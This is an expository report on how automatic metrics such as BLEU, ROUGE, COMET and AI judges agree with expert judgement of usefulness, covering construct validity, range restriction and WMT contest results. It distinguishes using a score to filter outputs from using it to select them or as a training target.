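# Automatic scores and expert judgement of usefulness: when a metric can filter outputs and when it cannot choose them

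## What is an automatic score, and what does it stand in for?

An automatic score, or metric, is a number that a program gives to a piece of work, such as a translation, a summary or some computer code, without a person judging that piece. People use these scores when there is more work to judge than anyone has time to read. For example, a local newspaper editor might have a hundred machine-written summaries of the same council meeting. She wants to print one and has time to read ten. A program can score all hundred in less time than she needs to read one. She could use the scores to discard the worst summaries and read some of the rest, or she could print the top-scoring summary without reading any.

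The editor wants a useful summary, one that serves its readers. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, measured usefulness by giving people a task, such as answering questions about a news story. They recorded how long the task took and how accurate the answers were when people worked from a summary instead of the full text. This required a thousand responses per task, and no newspaper will do that for a council meeting. The editor relies instead on expert judgement, meaning the assessment of someone qualified to do or use the work (here, her own). When she has no time for that either, she uses a score.

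The score is a proxy that people use because what they care about is hard to measure. Often it approximates an expert's verdict, which is also a guess about how well the summary will serve its readers. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) gives an example from science news, where the usual metrics measure similarity to another text, factual consistency or preference, rather than how much a reader learned. Construct validity is researchers' term for how well a measure captures its intended concept.

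### How programs compute a score

The simplest metrics compare the output with a reference, a model answer that a person wrote beforehand. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) defines a metric as a function that takes a reference and an output and returns a real number. Some of these functions do little more than count. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues built the classic example for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). Their program counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and divides each count by the number of such runs in the output. Each word of the reference can match only once, so an output of "the" repeated seven times scores 2/7 on single words, rather than a perfect score, if the reference contains "the" twice.

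Suppose the reference summary of the council meeting reads "The council rejected the plan to close the library." Two machine-written summaries come in. One is a good paraphrase and the other has the decision backwards. Ignoring capitals and full stops, the counts come out like this:

| Runs that match the reference | "Councillors voted down a proposal to shut the library." | "The council approved the plan to close the library." |
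|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Two words | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three words | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Four words | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.66 |

The last row gives the BLEU score, which is the geometric mean of the four fractions (the fourth root of their product). If the output is shorter than the reference, BLEU also multiplies this mean by a brevity penalty of e^(1−r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference. All three sentences here have nine words, so no penalty applies. The false summary scores 0.66 out of 1. The accurate one scores 0, because a single zero fraction makes the whole product zero. Even if BLEU used only single words and pairs, the accurate summary would score 0.20 and the false one 0.82. "Voted down" gets no credit because the reference has "rejected", while the one wrong verb lowers the false summary's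 score very little.

This is a harsh use of BLEU, which normally pools its counts over a whole test set. Papineni and colleagues also allowed several references for each sentence, so a second one with "voted down" would have helped, but somebody has to think of that wording in advance. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives a real example from a 2005 evaluation, where BLEU gave a translation no credit for "will not attend" because the reference had "would boycott".

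Other metrics match words less strictly. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes several from a contest at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. One, BERTScore, represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and pairs words whose numbers are similar, so "shut" can get some credit for matching "close".

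A metric can also be trained on human ratings. In the WMT contest, most of the human raters marked the errors in a translation and then moved a slider between 0 and 100, on which 33 meant "flawed" and 66 meant "good". *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) showed how to build a metric from human assessments like these. Its program runs the source text, the translation and a reference translation through a multilingual language model, which turns each into a list of numbers. A small network then combines the lists to predict a rating. Training adjusts the program to minimize the average squared gap between its predictions and the human ratings. The trained program can then rate translations that no person has looked at.

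COMET also has a version that doesn't use a reference, as *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains. This is the version that matters to the editor, because she has no reference summary of last night's meeting and wouldn't need a generated one if she did.

Code can be scored differently, by running it. A unit test feeds a piece of code a known input and checks the result. For example, a function that should add one to every number in a list must turn 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a solution as correct if it passed every test for its problem. They did not compare solutions with a reference because, as with paraphrases, a great many differently written programs do the same job. Tests can also score changes to large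 projects. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. A proposed change succeeds if it applies cleanly and the associated tests pass, especially those that failed before the original developers fixed the problem. A single attempt is scored only as a pass or a fail.

The newest kind is the AI judge, a language model asked to grade or compare outputs. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that AI judges are attractive because their instructions can direct them to particular aspects of a text. The editor could ask for a grade on whether the summary reports every vote, which a word count can't measure. The Tencent Hunyuan team, in *Hy-MT3* (2026), built an AI judge for translation called TransRubric. The model receives the source, the translation, the instructions given to the translator and,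 if there is one, a reference. It lists each error with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The team averages the scores of two different models.

Someone has to decide how much each error matters before a list of errors can be turned into one number. In its 2026 contest for programs that find translation errors, WMT (2026) starts from 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, stopping at zero. A translation with two major errors and one minor error scores 77.5, and so does a translation with nine minor errors, though an editor might well prefer one to the other.

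### Why people use them

In all of these methods, people first write the references, rate the old translations, compose the tests or draft the grading instructions, and a program then applies that work to any number of outputs. This was the original argument for BLEU. Papineni and colleagues complained that human evaluations of translation systems could take weeks or months and required labour that nobody could reuse, while developers needed to know the effect of changes they made every day. They presented their metric as an "understudy" (the U in BLEU) for skilled judges when people need evaluations quickly or often.

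Automatic scores are useful because they are fast, cheap and repeatable, so the same output gets the same score each time. These advantages are a little weaker for AI judges. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes them as much slower and more expensive than the older metrics. Their scores also vary between runs. When the Tencent team had TransRubric score 651 translations ten times each, the ten scores for a translation had a standard deviation of about 3.3 points on average. Neither drawback will matter much to someone who would otherwise have to read a hundred summaries by hand.

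### Filter, selector and training target

The editor can put the same hundred scores to different uses, and the uses are not equally demanding.

The editor can use the score as a filter, a rule that discards everything below some threshold and leaves the choice among the rest to someone else. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that filters programs this way. The system wrote many candidate solutions to each contest problem, ran them on the few example tests printed in the problem statement and discarded those that failed. It then grouped the remaining programs and submitted at most ten, about as many as the editor can read. A separate set of hidden tests determined whether any of the ten was right. This kind of filter only has to remove candidates that have no chance of being good. It can rank the good ones in the wrong order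 without doing harm, because a better check follows.

She can also use the score as a selector, which makes the final choice, usually by taking the output with the highest score. Chen and colleagues considered a tool that completes a programmer's code as they type. Such a tool should show only one suggestion and has no unit tests to check it against, so they picked the candidate to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token (a word or a piece of one). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that some translation systems similarly produce several candidates and re-rank them by estimated quality. A selector has to identify the best output among candidates that may all look good, and nobody checks its choice afterwards.

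A score with a threshold is a filter in this sense only if someone reads what passes, as the editor does. In 2026 WMT added a contest in detecting error-free translations. Teams whose programs give a score also submit a cut-off, and every translation that passes it counts as error-free. The contest's stated goal is to find text that WMT's organisers would call ready to publish without further human work. A program used this way discards the weak translations, but it also makes the final decision on the ones it passes.

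The third use is as a training target, where developers adjust the summarising system so that its outputs score higher. The practice is old. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues described translation systems whose developers set the internal weights by searching for the highest BLEU score. Unlike a filter or a selector, which works on existing outputs, a training target changes what the system produces. It pushes the system towards anything that raises the score, including kinds of output that nobody had in mind when they checked the score against human opinion. The worry that a measure loses its value once people aim at it is called Goodhart's law.

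Each of these uses relies more heavily on the score than the one before. A score could be adequate for removing the worst fifty summaries, doubtful for picking the best one and harmful as a goal for the next version of the software. Whether a metric is good depends on what it is used for, so the rest of this report keeps the three uses separate.

### Words for agreement and error

To find out whether a score is good enough for one of these uses, people compare it with expert judgement on outputs that have both. They usually summarise the comparison with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. Some correlations use the sizes of the numbers and others use only their order. Rei and colleagues used the second kind. They took every pair of outputs, counted the pairs that the metric put in the same order as people did,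 subtracted the pairs that it put in the opposite order (counting ties as opposite), and divided by the total number of pairs. If the editor ranks three summaries A, B, C and the score ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one does not, so the correlation is one third. It would also be one third if the score ranked them B, A, C, but this mistake would matter much more if the editor were going to print the top-ranked summary unread, because she would print B instead of A.

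Correlation describes a whole set of outputs, but a decision about a single output can be wrong in two ways. A false accept is an output that passes the threshold but that an expert would reject. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary in which the council "approved" the closure is a false accept, because it scores 0.66. So is a program that passes all its tests but is still wrong, which Li and colleagues call a false positive. A false reject is an output that falls below the threshold but that an expert would have accepted, such as the accurate summary that scores 0. A stricter threshold generally produces fewer false accepts and more false rejects. The editor will come across the false accepts in her ten summaries, but she never sees the false rejects because the filter has removed them.

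Finally, a score can be used to judge a single output or a whole system. At the item level, it applies to one output, such as the sentence about the library. At the system level, people combine the scores of many outputs to compare the systems that made them. If one summarising program averages 0.41 over a thousand meetings and another averages 0.36, the first looks better. A metric can be wrong about many single items and still rank systems correctly if its errors even out. Papineni and colleagues relied on this for BLEU. They wrote that a translation with the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" is penalised heavily if all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia", but every system runs the same risk, so the effect cancels over a large test set. They asked only that BLEU match human judgement on average. That is enough for a publisher deciding which summarising program to buy,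 but the editor has to judge a hundred summaries of one meeting one by one, so she can't rely on averaging to cancel the errors in their scores.

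## What does a single number leave out about usefulness?

If a metric consistently measures something other than usefulness, averaging its scores over many outputs won't correct the error, and the scores can still look very precise. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because nobody can observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly to check whether a test measured it correctly.

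### Construct validity

A test is easiest to validate when it predicts something people can observe later. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) describes the usual check, in which the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict, and computes the correlation between the two. A firm could check a typing test this way by counting the pages its new typists produce. For traits such as anxiety, which have no comparable direct measure, the paper sets out the idea of construct validity. Researchers have to support construct validity with indirect evidence, for instance by showing that a test agrees with other tests of the same trait and not with tests of different ones.

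In *Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1987) took the idea further, arguing that all validity is construct validity and that it takes several lines of evidence to support. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he added that validity also covers the values a score implies and the social consequences of using it. On this view, nobody can declare a metric valid once and for all. The newspaper editor has to ask whether her metric is valid for discarding the worst summaries, and ask again before she lets it choose the one she prints.

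A measure can miss part of the concept it is meant to capture, which testing specialists call construct underrepresentation. A driving test held entirely in a car park has this fault. A measure can also be affected by something irrelevant to the concept, which specialists call construct-irrelevant variance. If the written part of the driving test has convoluted questions, it partly measures how well people read. One measure can easily have both faults.

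Both are common in AI benchmarks, which are sets of tasks and scoring rules used to compare AI systems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. For each article, the experts recorded what its authors wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored them and what they concluded. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

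Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, for concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. While 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference, only 13.0% used any human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

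Bean and colleagues give an example of each fault. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle large numbers. And 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which some models have trouble producing. A model can then lose marks for reasoning because it formatted its answer incorrectly.

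The review covers research articles up to 2024, and benchmark design has changed since. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in May 2026 that developers were turning to tests based on actual work, such as OpenAI's GDPval, which scores legal documents and engineering drawings. Tests like these cover more of what people want from a system, but their designers still have to decide what makes a legal document good, which depends on who needs it and why.

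### Useful to whom, and for what

*Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering* (Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues, 2021) studied what makes an answer useful by asking the people who wanted the answers. Twelve participants supplied 28 questions each, about two thirds of them from their own recent web searches. Another participant answered each question, and the team also copied an answer from Google's results page. The asker then rated both answers for usefulness on a five-point scale and also rated twelve other aspects, such as correctness, completeness, brevity, originality and fluency.

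Which aspects mattered depended on the kind of question. For open questions, such as how to prune a pear tree or which of two things is better, relevance and completeness each had a correlation of 0.65 with usefulness, and the amount of detail had a correlation of 0.63. For questions with a short factual answer, such as what year a war ended, relevance still mattered (0.55), but the correlation for detail fell to 0.28, which the team could not distinguish from zero in this smaller sample. A metric that rewards detail would thus do reasonably well on open questions and badly on factual ones.

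The participants who wrote answers knew that their job was to be useful to the asker, and they could consult the internet. They also estimated how useful each answer would be, but their estimates barely matched the askers' ratings. The correlation was 0.16, again not distinguishable from zero.

Another result seems to suggest the opposite. How important or difficult the question was to the asker made almost no difference to the ratings, and Cambazoglu and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends much more on the answer itself than on its context. But only one asker rated each answer, so the study could not show whether someone else with the same question but a different need would have rated it differently.

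*Task-based evaluation of text summarization using Relevance Prediction* (Hobson, Dorr and colleagues, 2007) measures usefulness on one task, in which someone searching a news archive reads a short summary of each story and decides whether to open it. A useful summary leads to the right decision in less time than the story would take to read. In the first experiment, 20 students judged whether stories were about a given event, such as the Oklahoma City bombing. They saw either the full story or one of nine kinds of stand-in, each at most 75 characters long. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the trained annotators' judgement.

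The team also computed ROUGE scores. ROUGE is a relative of BLEU that measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the output, rather than the reverse. These are some of the results, with ROUGE calculated on single words:

| What the student saw | Accurate decisions | Seconds per story | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full story | 85.1% | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Summary written by a person | 81.5% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
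| Original headline | 78.7% | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| First 75 characters of the story | 74.8% | 6.6 | 0.26 |
| Output of a topic-finding program | 67.5% | 6.5 | 0.13 |

The full story has by far the highest ROUGE score, because a text of about 600 words contains nearly every word that a short reference might use. But it is useless as a summary because it saves the reader no time. Its high score is a very clear case of construct-irrelevant variance, and Hobson and colleagues left the full stories out when they compared ROUGE with the students' accuracy.

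The human-written summaries ranked second of the ten for accuracy but ninth on ROUGE. The opening 75 characters had the best ROUGE score of all the short texts, but students did somewhat worse with them, though the difference was not statistically reliable. An archive that selected texts by ROUGE would have shown its readers the opening words and discarded the human-written summaries. Hobson and colleagues suspect that ROUGE is a poor guide whenever a writer uses new words instead of copying them from the story.

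A score also depends on whose decision counts as right. In a second experiment, ten people judged stories from a short text and later from the full story, and the team checked whether each person's two decisions matched. With the written summaries, they matched 81.3% of the time. Decisions made from the summaries matched the annotators' verdicts only 67.7% of the time, but the summaries explain little of that disagreement, because people who read the full stories agreed with the annotators just 70.7% of the time. Scoring the summaries against the annotators' verdicts would have marked them down for a disagreement between people.

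Newspaper headlines did worse than the written summaries in this experiment, at 76.0%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In 117 of 600 decisions based on headlines, people dismissed a story they later considered relevant, compared with 77 for the summaries. One headline was "There he goes again!" A searcher can't tell from it what the story is about, but its author was trying to make people buy the paper, and it may have been better for that purpose than the summary.

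Usefulness also depends on how much work an output leaves for the person who receives it. A program that passes its tests counts as a success whether a colleague can check it in one minute or needs an hour. Kyunghyang Shinmun cites a survey by the software company Harness in which developers said that AI helped them produce code faster, and that they spent 31% of their working time checking code and fixing bugs. An office worker told the newspaper that AI output often looked well organised but had errors in the middle, and that finding them could take more time than the tool saved.

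Even the newest models can score highly and still draw this kind of complaint. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is among the leaders on many benchmarks. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that most user feedback was nonetheless negative, and that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

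### The weights inside a total

Suppose the editor accepts that usefulness has several parts and asks for a score out of 10 on each. She gets these figures for two summaries of the council meeting:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Summary B | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

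With equal weights, she should print B. If accuracy gets 70% of the weight, completeness 20% and brevity 10%, she should print A. Only the weights have changed, and she may accept all six scores. If completeness and brevity share the remaining weight equally, A scores higher than B once the weight on accuracy passes about 54%. She can't determine by measuring the summaries whether accuracy should get more or less weight than that.

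The weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and that judgement differs between readers. A resident who wants to know whether the library is closing may be happy with B. A lawyer preparing a challenge to the decision needs A, and would probably give brevity no weight. Someone who sees only "7.3" and "6.0" can't tell that anyone chose the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, because they treat a point of brevity as worth exactly as much as a point of accuracy.

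Adding up scores also lets a strength in one area offset a failure in another. A summary that scores 2 for accuracy and 10 for both completeness and brevity has an equal-weight average of 7.3, the same as B. It might be concise and thorough but get the result of a vote wrong. An editor would reject it because she requires a summary to be accurate before she considers its other merits. A weighted average cannot represent that requirement.

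Developers can train a program to learn the balance from people's ratings, as COMET does for translation, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. But the program reproduces the average balance across its raters, which may not suit either readers like the resident or readers like the lawyer.

### An average over many attempts

A single score can also combine results from different occasions. If a tool is right 97% of the time, its user will want to know whether they can predict when it will be wrong.

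Two programs, P and Q, can both average 97% on the same 100 questions but fail in different ways. P always fails the same three questions and gets the rest right, while Q has a 3% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. If the editor asks every question four times, P will be right all four times on 97 questions, but Q will be on only about 89, because 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885. The editor can learn which three questions not to give P, but she has to check all of Q's answers.

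*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in current models. The Google team wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the team gave credit only for being right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five could solve at least one question in every family, so their lower scores reflect inconsistency.

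The figures overstate how often these models make mistakes in ordinary use, because the team built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The gap between the two ways of counting is still informative, because both use the same questions. The single-try figure is relevant to someone who reads every answer, but the consistency figure is much closer to what a newspaper needs if it wants to publish summaries every night with nobody checking them.

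The overall average also gives little information about the types of error a model makes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. An editor who works only with text can therefore expect fewer failures than the average, and someone who uses the same model to read charts should expect more.

### Scoring more dimensions

A defender of automatic scores could reply that these omissions can be fixed. If a metric ignores brevity, someone can add a score for brevity. Kelly and colleagues noticed that averages hide inconsistency, so they created a measure of consistency. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark designers separately measure each component of a concept. An AI judge can do this cheaply.

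The reply is right that an editor learns more from six scores than from one, and we know of no quality of a summary that a program could never score. But accepting it means giving up the claim that a single number is enough, and several numbers settle the choice only when one summary is at least as good as its rival on every dimension. In that case, no choice of weights could put the rival ahead. Adding dimensions makes such clear cases rarer. If the results on each dimension were independent coin tosses, one of two summaries would win on every dimension a quarter of the time with three dimensions, but only once in 2,048 comparisons with twelve. For all other pairs, someone has to decide how much each dimension is worth.

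Real dimensions overlap, so the true odds are better than that, but overlap can also distort a total score. In the study by Cambazoglu and colleagues, the askers' ratings for completeness correlated at 0.65 to 0.67 with their ratings for relevance, correctness and detail. Adding up all four ratings would count much of the same merit several times, giving it more weight than anyone had decided on.

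There is little evidence on whether scoring a longer list of aspects helps find the best output, and it is not very encouraging. Cambazoglu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Shah and Pomerantz had crowd workers rate answers from a question-and-answer site on 13 aspects, then trained a program to predict the best answers from those ratings. The program did worse than a rule that gave every answer the most common label. This may be because the workers were rating answers to strangers' questions. When Cambazoglu's team had people rate answers to their own questions, several aspects correlated with usefulness. But those ratings came from the askers themselves, and the standard metrics the team tried captured the important aspects only weakly.

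A program could perhaps learn one editor's preferences from her past choices, including which qualities she requires and how her priorities change between the front page and the weekly round-up. That could work well for one person with a settled purpose, but the program would need her own judgements to learn from, and new ones whenever her purpose changed.

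## How closely do automatic scores agree with experts?

Automatic scores agree with expert ratings to very different degrees for whole systems and for single outputs. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, August 2026) reports figures for both. The team transcribed the radio traffic of a light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay and had nine language models play the controller with varying instructions and context, producing 19,440 replies. They scored each reply against the real controller's words using ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that accounts for word order.

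ROUGE-L was compared with ratings from another language model, GPT-5.5, not from a controller. GPT-5.5 rated 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including safety and operational correctness. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.93 with these ratings when the results were averaged for each of the nine models, and about 0.5 on single replies. A metric that turns whole sentences into lists of numbers and compares those had a correlation of only 0.09 on single replies, because everything controllers say is similar in meaning.

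One human expert then rated 180 of the replies. The correlation between the expert and the AI judge was 0.67 on single replies and 0.86 across the nine models. Both figures are probably too high, because the expert could see the judge's marks while rating. The 0.93 therefore measures how well ROUGE-L agrees with an AI judge that agrees imperfectly with one person.

### What averaging removes

Averaging explains most of the gap between 0.93 and 0.5, because errors that are as likely to help one model as another largely cancel out, as Papineni and colleagues expected of BLEU. Averaging over n replies divides the typical error on one reply by √n.

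If one summarising program is truly better than another by 2 points out of 100, and a metric's error on a single summary has a standard deviation of 15 points, the metric ranks the better program higher about 54% of the time when it scores one summary from each, barely better than chance. When its scores are averaged over a thousand summaries from each program, it ranks the better one higher 99.9% of the time.

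But suppose the metric also gives the second program 3 undeserved points on every summary, perhaps because that program copies its phrasing from the council's minutes. The second program now leads by 1 point on average, and averaging over more summaries doesn't shrink the 3-point error. With a thousand summaries the metric ranks the worse program first about 93% of the time, and with ten thousand it practically always does.

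Ghazanfari and colleagues found an error of this kind when, in some runs, they showed the models a complete transcript from a different flight. This raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models, but the AI judge's overall rating rose by only 0.036 points, which the team could not distinguish from no change. The replies sounded more like a controller's but were no more correct, so anyone tuning the system by ROUGE-L would have counted the change as an improvement.

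Translation metrics can be similarly biased between languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that they scored equally good translations differently depending on the language. A plain average across languages then disagreed with human judgement. The paper proposes putting each language's scores on a common scale before averaging, but this helps only with biases that are already known.

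Even with a correlation of 0.93, a metric can be wrong about which system is best, because a couple of swaps near the top of the ranking barely lower the correlation. Averaged over the four main conditions of the air traffic experiment, ROUGE-L puts Claude-Sonnet-4.6 first with 0.277 and GPT-5.4 third with 0.246, but the AI judge gave GPT-5.4 its highest overall rating. ROUGE-L may have ranked the wrong model first, or the judge, GPT-5.5, may have been biased towards a related model, since the team excluded GPT-5.5 from the comparison but included two models from the GPT-5.4 family. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.93 is also compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99.

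### Why agreement falls among the best candidates

The newspaper editor has to choose among summaries that already look good, which is harder than telling good ones from bad ones. If a hundred summaries range from gibberish to excellent, almost any metric can tell the best from the worst, and those easy comparisons raise the correlation. Without the gibberish, the remaining summaries have similar scores, but the metric's errors are just as large.

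Statisticians call this range restriction, and a formula gives its size:

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group and r′ is the correlation among the candidates kept. k is the standard deviation of scores among the candidates kept, divided by the standard deviation in the full group.

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the experts' ratings into a part the score predicts and a part it does not. If the total variance is 1, these parts are r² and 1 − r². Keeping only the high-scoring outputs multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by k, so the predicted part shrinks to r²k² while the other part stays the same. The predicted part's share of the new total is r²k² / (1 − r² + r²k²), and r′ is the square root of that share.

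With r = 0.8 and k = 0.4, the correlation drops to 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. The score accounts for 22% of the variance in expert ratings among the candidates kept, compared with 64% in the full group.

This is roughly the editor's position if she keeps the top ten of her hundred summaries. When scores follow a bell curve, k depends only on the share of outputs kept:

| Outputs kept | k | r′ if r = 0.8 | r′ if r = 0.5 |
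|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The calculation assumes that ratings rise linearly with the score and vary by the same amount at every score. Real metrics often break both assumptions. A metric that gives every decent output the top score will do worse than the table suggests, because it cannot rank those outputs.

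Range restriction also affects the air traffic results. To save money, Ghazanfari and colleagues had the AI judge rate only the 25 replies most similar to the real controller's in each combination of model and conditions, or 23% of the total. The correlation of 0.5 on single replies is therefore probably too low for the full set. If the scores followed a bell curve and the team had used a single cut-off for all replies, 0.5 among the replies kept would correspond to about 0.77 among all of them. The true correction is probably smaller, because differences between the combinations restored some of the spread. For the human expert's sample, the team deliberately included replies that the judge had rated high, middling and low, and covering the whole scale tends to raise a correlation.

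*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests 14 systems that write captions describing how a person in a recording speaks. Thirteen listeners heard the recordings and chose the better caption in each of 100 pairs. A panel of three AI judges agreed with the majority of listeners on 85.9% of the pairs. Agreement fell to 73.3% where the panel's scores were nearly tied and rose to 93.3% where they were furthest apart. The panel's ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.895 with the listeners' ranking. A publisher could probably rely on the panel to choose a captioning system, but anyone using it to choose between two captions with nearly tied scores can expect it to disagree with most listeners about a quarter of the time.

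### From BLEU to the contests of 2025 and 2026

Researchers found this pattern in BLEU long before AI judges existed. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Ehud Reiter (2018) gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to compare translation systems during development, but not to evaluate single texts or score anything other than translation.

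Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn's *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) then cast doubt on some of the system-level evidence by showing that a few unusually bad systems could account for much of a high correlation. This is the reverse of range restriction, since adding one very bad system widens the range of quality and makes every metric look more accurate. Mixtral-8x7B may have had this effect in the air traffic experiment, where it came last on every measure and often wrote explanations instead of radio messages.

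The yearly WMT contests now test metrics at both the system level and the item level. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues measured system-level agreement by checking, for pairs of translation systems, whether the metric and the human raters agreed on which was better and with what certainty. At the item level, they compared pairs of translations of the same text and counted how often the metric agreed with the rater on which was better or that the two were equal.

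Both the ratings and the item-level measure changed in 2026. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, their account of a contest entry, note that WMT introduced a new "contrastive" scheme that year, in which raters assess several translations at once. The item-level measure became a correlation between the differences in a metric's scores and the differences in people's ratings. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 results for eight translation directions. The figures for the two years are not comparable with each other, but the order of the metrics within each year is informative:

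| Metric | 2025, systems | 2025, items | 2026, systems | 2026, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF (matches runs of characters) | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |

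In 2025 the AI judge, GPT-4.1, was best at ranking systems and worst of these five at ranking single translations, where it scored 0.489. Lavie and colleagues included two control metrics that lack essential information, and these show how low that score is. One uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. It agreed with the raters on 0.193 of the pairs, which must be about the share that the raters considered equal. Choosing the better translation in each pair by coin toss would therefore score around 0.40. The other control uses only the translation, so it can detect clumsy writing but not whether the meaning is right. It scored 0.494, slightly more than GPT-4.1.

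One AI judge did better that year. It used OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and scored 0.549 on single translations and 0.846 on systems when it had a reference to consult. But simple character-matching still beat it on single translations. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, though they point out that they had chosen long and difficult texts in an unusually wide range of languages. The older metrics also depended on good references. BLEU's system-level agreement was 0.15 lower for languages with poor human reference translations.

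Automatic scores in the 2025 contest also had errors that favoured particular systems. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on metrics, so the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that its automatic scores might be biased. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's barely changed, presumably because few people still tune for it.

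Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large a difference in BLEU between two systems has to be before human raters are likely to agree with it. On a scale of 0 to 100, a lead of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that the lead is statistically significant, meaning that it isn't an accident of which texts were in the test. The lead has to be 3.0 points for 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. An improvement of 2 points may therefore be a real gain in BLEU without readers rating the translations any higher.

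By 2026 the AI judge led at both levels without seeing a reference translation, which is the strongest result so far for automation in translation. Its item-level correlation of 0.736 still accounts for only about 54% of the variance in how far apart people rated two translations. Some of the remaining variance must come from disagreement among the raters.

### AI judges beside human raters

Experts also disagree with one another, so a fair test of an AI judge compares its agreement with experts to their agreement with each other. The automated grader for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from actual jobs, picks the better of two pieces of work. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. By this measure, the grader was nearly as good as a second expert.

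The Tencent team reports that its AI judge, TransRubric, did better than most human annotators. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them into a final score for each translation. For every pair of translations of the same text, the team checked whether each rater preferred the one with the higher final score. The annotators did so for 54.7% of pairs on average. TransRubric did so for 59.9%, which was better than seven of the ten annotators. If anything, the annotators had an advantage, because the final scores were built from their own.

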